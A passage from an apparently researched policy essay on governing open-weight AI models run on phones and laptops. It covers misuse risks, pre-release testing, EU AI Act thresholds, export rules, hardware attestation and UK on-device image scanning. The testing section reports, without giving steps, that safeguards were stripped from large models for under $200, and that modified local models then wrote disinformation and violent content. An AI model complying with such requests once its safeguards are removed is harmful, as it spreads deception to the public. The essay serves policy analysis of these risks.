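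That lead is still somewhat useful for defense. Sastry and colleagues want society to use the powerful models it can govern to build defenses before similar capabilities reach hardware outside its control. For instance, a company could use a strong cloud model to find and fix flaws in its software before attackers can find them with a local model.

### Which harms need only a small model

Even weak language models can write deceptive text. Sokhansanj cites studies in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote persuasive propaganda. In another study, election disinformation from small models such as Llama 2 and Phi-2 was indistinguishable from human writing in more than half of cases. Much better models now fit on a laptop. At 50 tokens per second, a laptop could write more than 8,000 posts a day, each 500 tokens long.

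A propaganda campaign needs accounts and an audience as well as text. When a Russian-backed outlet started using GPT-3, its daily output of articles rose 2.4 times, far less than the model could have produced. Social networks can still remove false accounts without knowing which model wrote the posts. Phishing emails, cloned voices and fake images also need only modest models. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that an image generator could already run on a phone.

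A small model can write a convincing phishing email, but finding new vulnerabilities and carrying out a long attack are easier with a strong model that can work for hours. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has a commercial interest in this argument, though it may still be right. Someone who wants to run one of the largest open-weight models may have to rent a server. The customer checks that Heim and colleagues propose could then help investigators, if governments extended them to smaller customers.

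In biology, a model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Evo, a model that generates DNA and protein sequences, has only 7 billion parameters and runs on a high-end desktop computer. The revoked US order accounted for this by setting its threshold for biological models at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Sokhansanj knew of no reports by mid-2025 that anyone had used generative AI to make harmful biological or chemical material. Doing so would also require laboratory work and supplies, which governments can control separately.

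Some harmful uses, such as running thousands of agents at once or analyzing the messages of a whole population, need a data center because they take far more computing than a few laptops can provide. But a state that does either is likely to have its own data centers, and Ansari found no adequate control against a state running its own models.

Evidence about the misuse of local models is limited. Sokhansanj acknowledges that most of it comes from cloud models, because misuse on a private machine is hard to trace. The lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that local misuse is rare.

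### Tests and duties before release

A developer can't recall weights after publishing them, so it has to test the model first. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) look for a middle path between releasing everything and releasing nothing. For example, a developer could test whether a model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, and withhold the weights if it does.

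The test has to cover the model without its safeguards, because users can remove them. Sokhansanj describes researchers who removed nearly all the safeguards from models with up to 70 billion parameters for less than $200, with little apparent loss of ability. In an informal test in May 2025, Sokhansanj found that cloud models almost always refused to write election disinformation, while local ones generally complied. Most of the local models refused a request for violent content, but a version modified to remove its safeguards did not. Training a model to refuse can therefore stop casual misuse, but not a determined user.

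Testing has other limits. A group of biology researchers promised to evaluate their models before release, but by mid-2025 they had not agreed which capabilities would require an evaluation. A model can also become more capable after release, when other people connect it to new tools. A good test result still provides more assurance than no test, especially for the few capabilities that could cause mass casualties.

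The EU's AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty. Developers of general-purpose models must meet basic requirements, such as publishing a summary of their training data, though the Act exempts open-source models from some of its rules. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, test it against attacks, reduce the risks and maintain good cybersecurity.

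Models built for phones normally fall well below that threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a conventional 3-billion-parameter model trained on 9 trillion tokens needs about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, a sixtieth of the threshold. Regulators can't identify a small model with a dangerous specialty from the number of operations alone, though they can also use broader criteria. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), also by Ansari, warns that distillation lets developers build models with comparable capabilities using much less compute.

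Jurisdiction also limits oversight. Sokhansanj expects that EU regulators would probably never see a local model that someone outside the EU had derived from a regulated one. China is a major source of open-weight models, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for both openness and tighter control of risks. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. Until it does, American and European legal duties will cover only some of the models that people can download.

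Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that open models should not be banned, but that their developers, like those of closed models, should reduce foreseeable risks. This seems the most defensible position because it places the duty on the last company that can act before control of the model is lost.

Organizations that use local models openly are easier to oversee than anonymous individuals. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) describes a Raspberry Pi system that can record which passages it retrieved and why it answered or declined a question. A hospital could show such logs to an inspector, and they would suit the AI Act's record-keeping rules where those apply. The logs would reveal little about someone who wanted to hide, because the device's owner controls them.

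### Export rules and hardware attestation

Export rules for chips can make it harder for foreign companies to train new models, but they do not affect weights that are already public. A 20 GB model, like the one Shams ran on an iPhone, takes less than half an hour to download at 100 megabits per second. The rules also do not cover most hardware. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022. This narrow scope protects consumers but leaves phones and laptops outside the rules.

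Governments could apply export rules to the weights themselves. A US rule published in January 2025 covered some closed models but excluded any whose weights were public, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. By September 2026, US officials were discussing sanctions over Chinese open models. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

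Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access, while doing little about domestic misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also opposes export controls that don't achieve their aims, and emphasizes the role of firms that provide access to models. These firms are often in a good position to act, but only while people get their AI through them, and someone who runs a downloaded model no longer needs to.

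Hardware attestation could in theory extend oversight to the device. A chip could prove which software it is running, or block models that lack official approval. Ansari treats control of the hardware as the fallback for open-weight models on consumer machines, because there is no other way to monitor them.

This would be much harder than attestation in a private cloud, where a phone can refuse to send data to a server that fails the check. No one makes that check on an offline laptop. The chip would have to enforce the rule by itself, but harmless and dangerous models both consist mainly of matrix multiplications, so the arithmetic doesn't reveal what a model is for. Devices already in use would also lack the feature, and replacing most phones would take about four years even if every new one had it.

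*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that chips able to examine what they compute would contain at least a government-mandated security vulnerability, and at worst would let the government watch all AI computing on them. Attackers could look for the same vulnerability, so everyone's hardware would become less secure in order to catch a few users. That is a strong reason to limit such features to data centers, which have fewer chips and much less personal data to expose.

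### Checks on personal devices

The UK government is already planning checks on personal devices, though for nude images rather than misuse of AI. In June 2026, its *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* noted that existing nudity detection didn't cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging apps. The government wanted Apple and Google to block nudity across the whole device by default and let users turn the block off only after an age check.

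Three months later, the minister responsible told Parliament that the two companies' commitments "do not meet the scale of this crisis". *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* promised a law requiring protections on devices, though the government would reconsider if companies built them first. A phone's NPU could run the checks these protections need.

Supporters have a good reason to focus on the device, because a check in the camera could stop a picture from being taken, and a check on a server comes too late to prevent that. Nandy cited an Internet Watch Foundation estimate that children themselves made 91% of the images in question, which abusers then use for blackmail. The National Crime Agency likewise says that device restrictions could prevent some of the most serious abuse.

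The messaging company Signal says the UK plan to scan devices for nude images is surveillance. In *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2026), it objects that people would have to prove their age or let software scan everything on their devices, and that the plan would give Apple, Google and Microsoft more control over personal information. Supporters reply that the phone would check images locally and not upload them (TechSpot, *Signal attacks UK plan to scan devices for nude images*, 2026). Signal calls that promise "cold comfort" because it expects governments to extend the system to other content they consider harmful (Brussels Signal, *Signal accuses UK of creating a mass surveillance system*, 2026).

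The harm from a false match depends largely on what the phone does next. If the software wrongly flags one harmless picture in 1,000, and 50 million phones each take 1,000 pictures a year, it will make 50 million mistakes a year. Those mistakes would be a nuisance if the phone only blocked the pictures, but that error rate would be intolerable if it also reported owners to the police. Nandy's statement describes blocking, which is much milder. But Signal's worry about expansion is reasonable, since a software update could add reporting to a system that already examines every picture.

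Monitoring how people use local language models would be more intrusive still. Prompts can include medical questions, legal problems and political plans. Sokhansanj notes that hospitals and lawyers use local models because they have to keep information confidential. The authorities could distinguish private data analysis from the creation of harmful deepfakes only by monitoring personal computers, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of individual rights. Such monitoring is most dangerous under governments that punish dissent. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) presents open-weight models as a tool for activists who oppose authoritarian rule.

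Cloud providers already screen prompts, and a filter on the device could refuse dangerous requests without reporting them to anyone. This works for the models built into phones, which Apple and Google can update, but not for an open-weight model on a computer whose owner chooses the software. Compulsory monitoring would therefore mostly affect people who leave their devices as the manufacturer set them up, and would miss many of those it was meant to catch. Searching a suspect's computer under a warrant affects far fewer people and can turn up evidence even if the model has never been connected to the internet.
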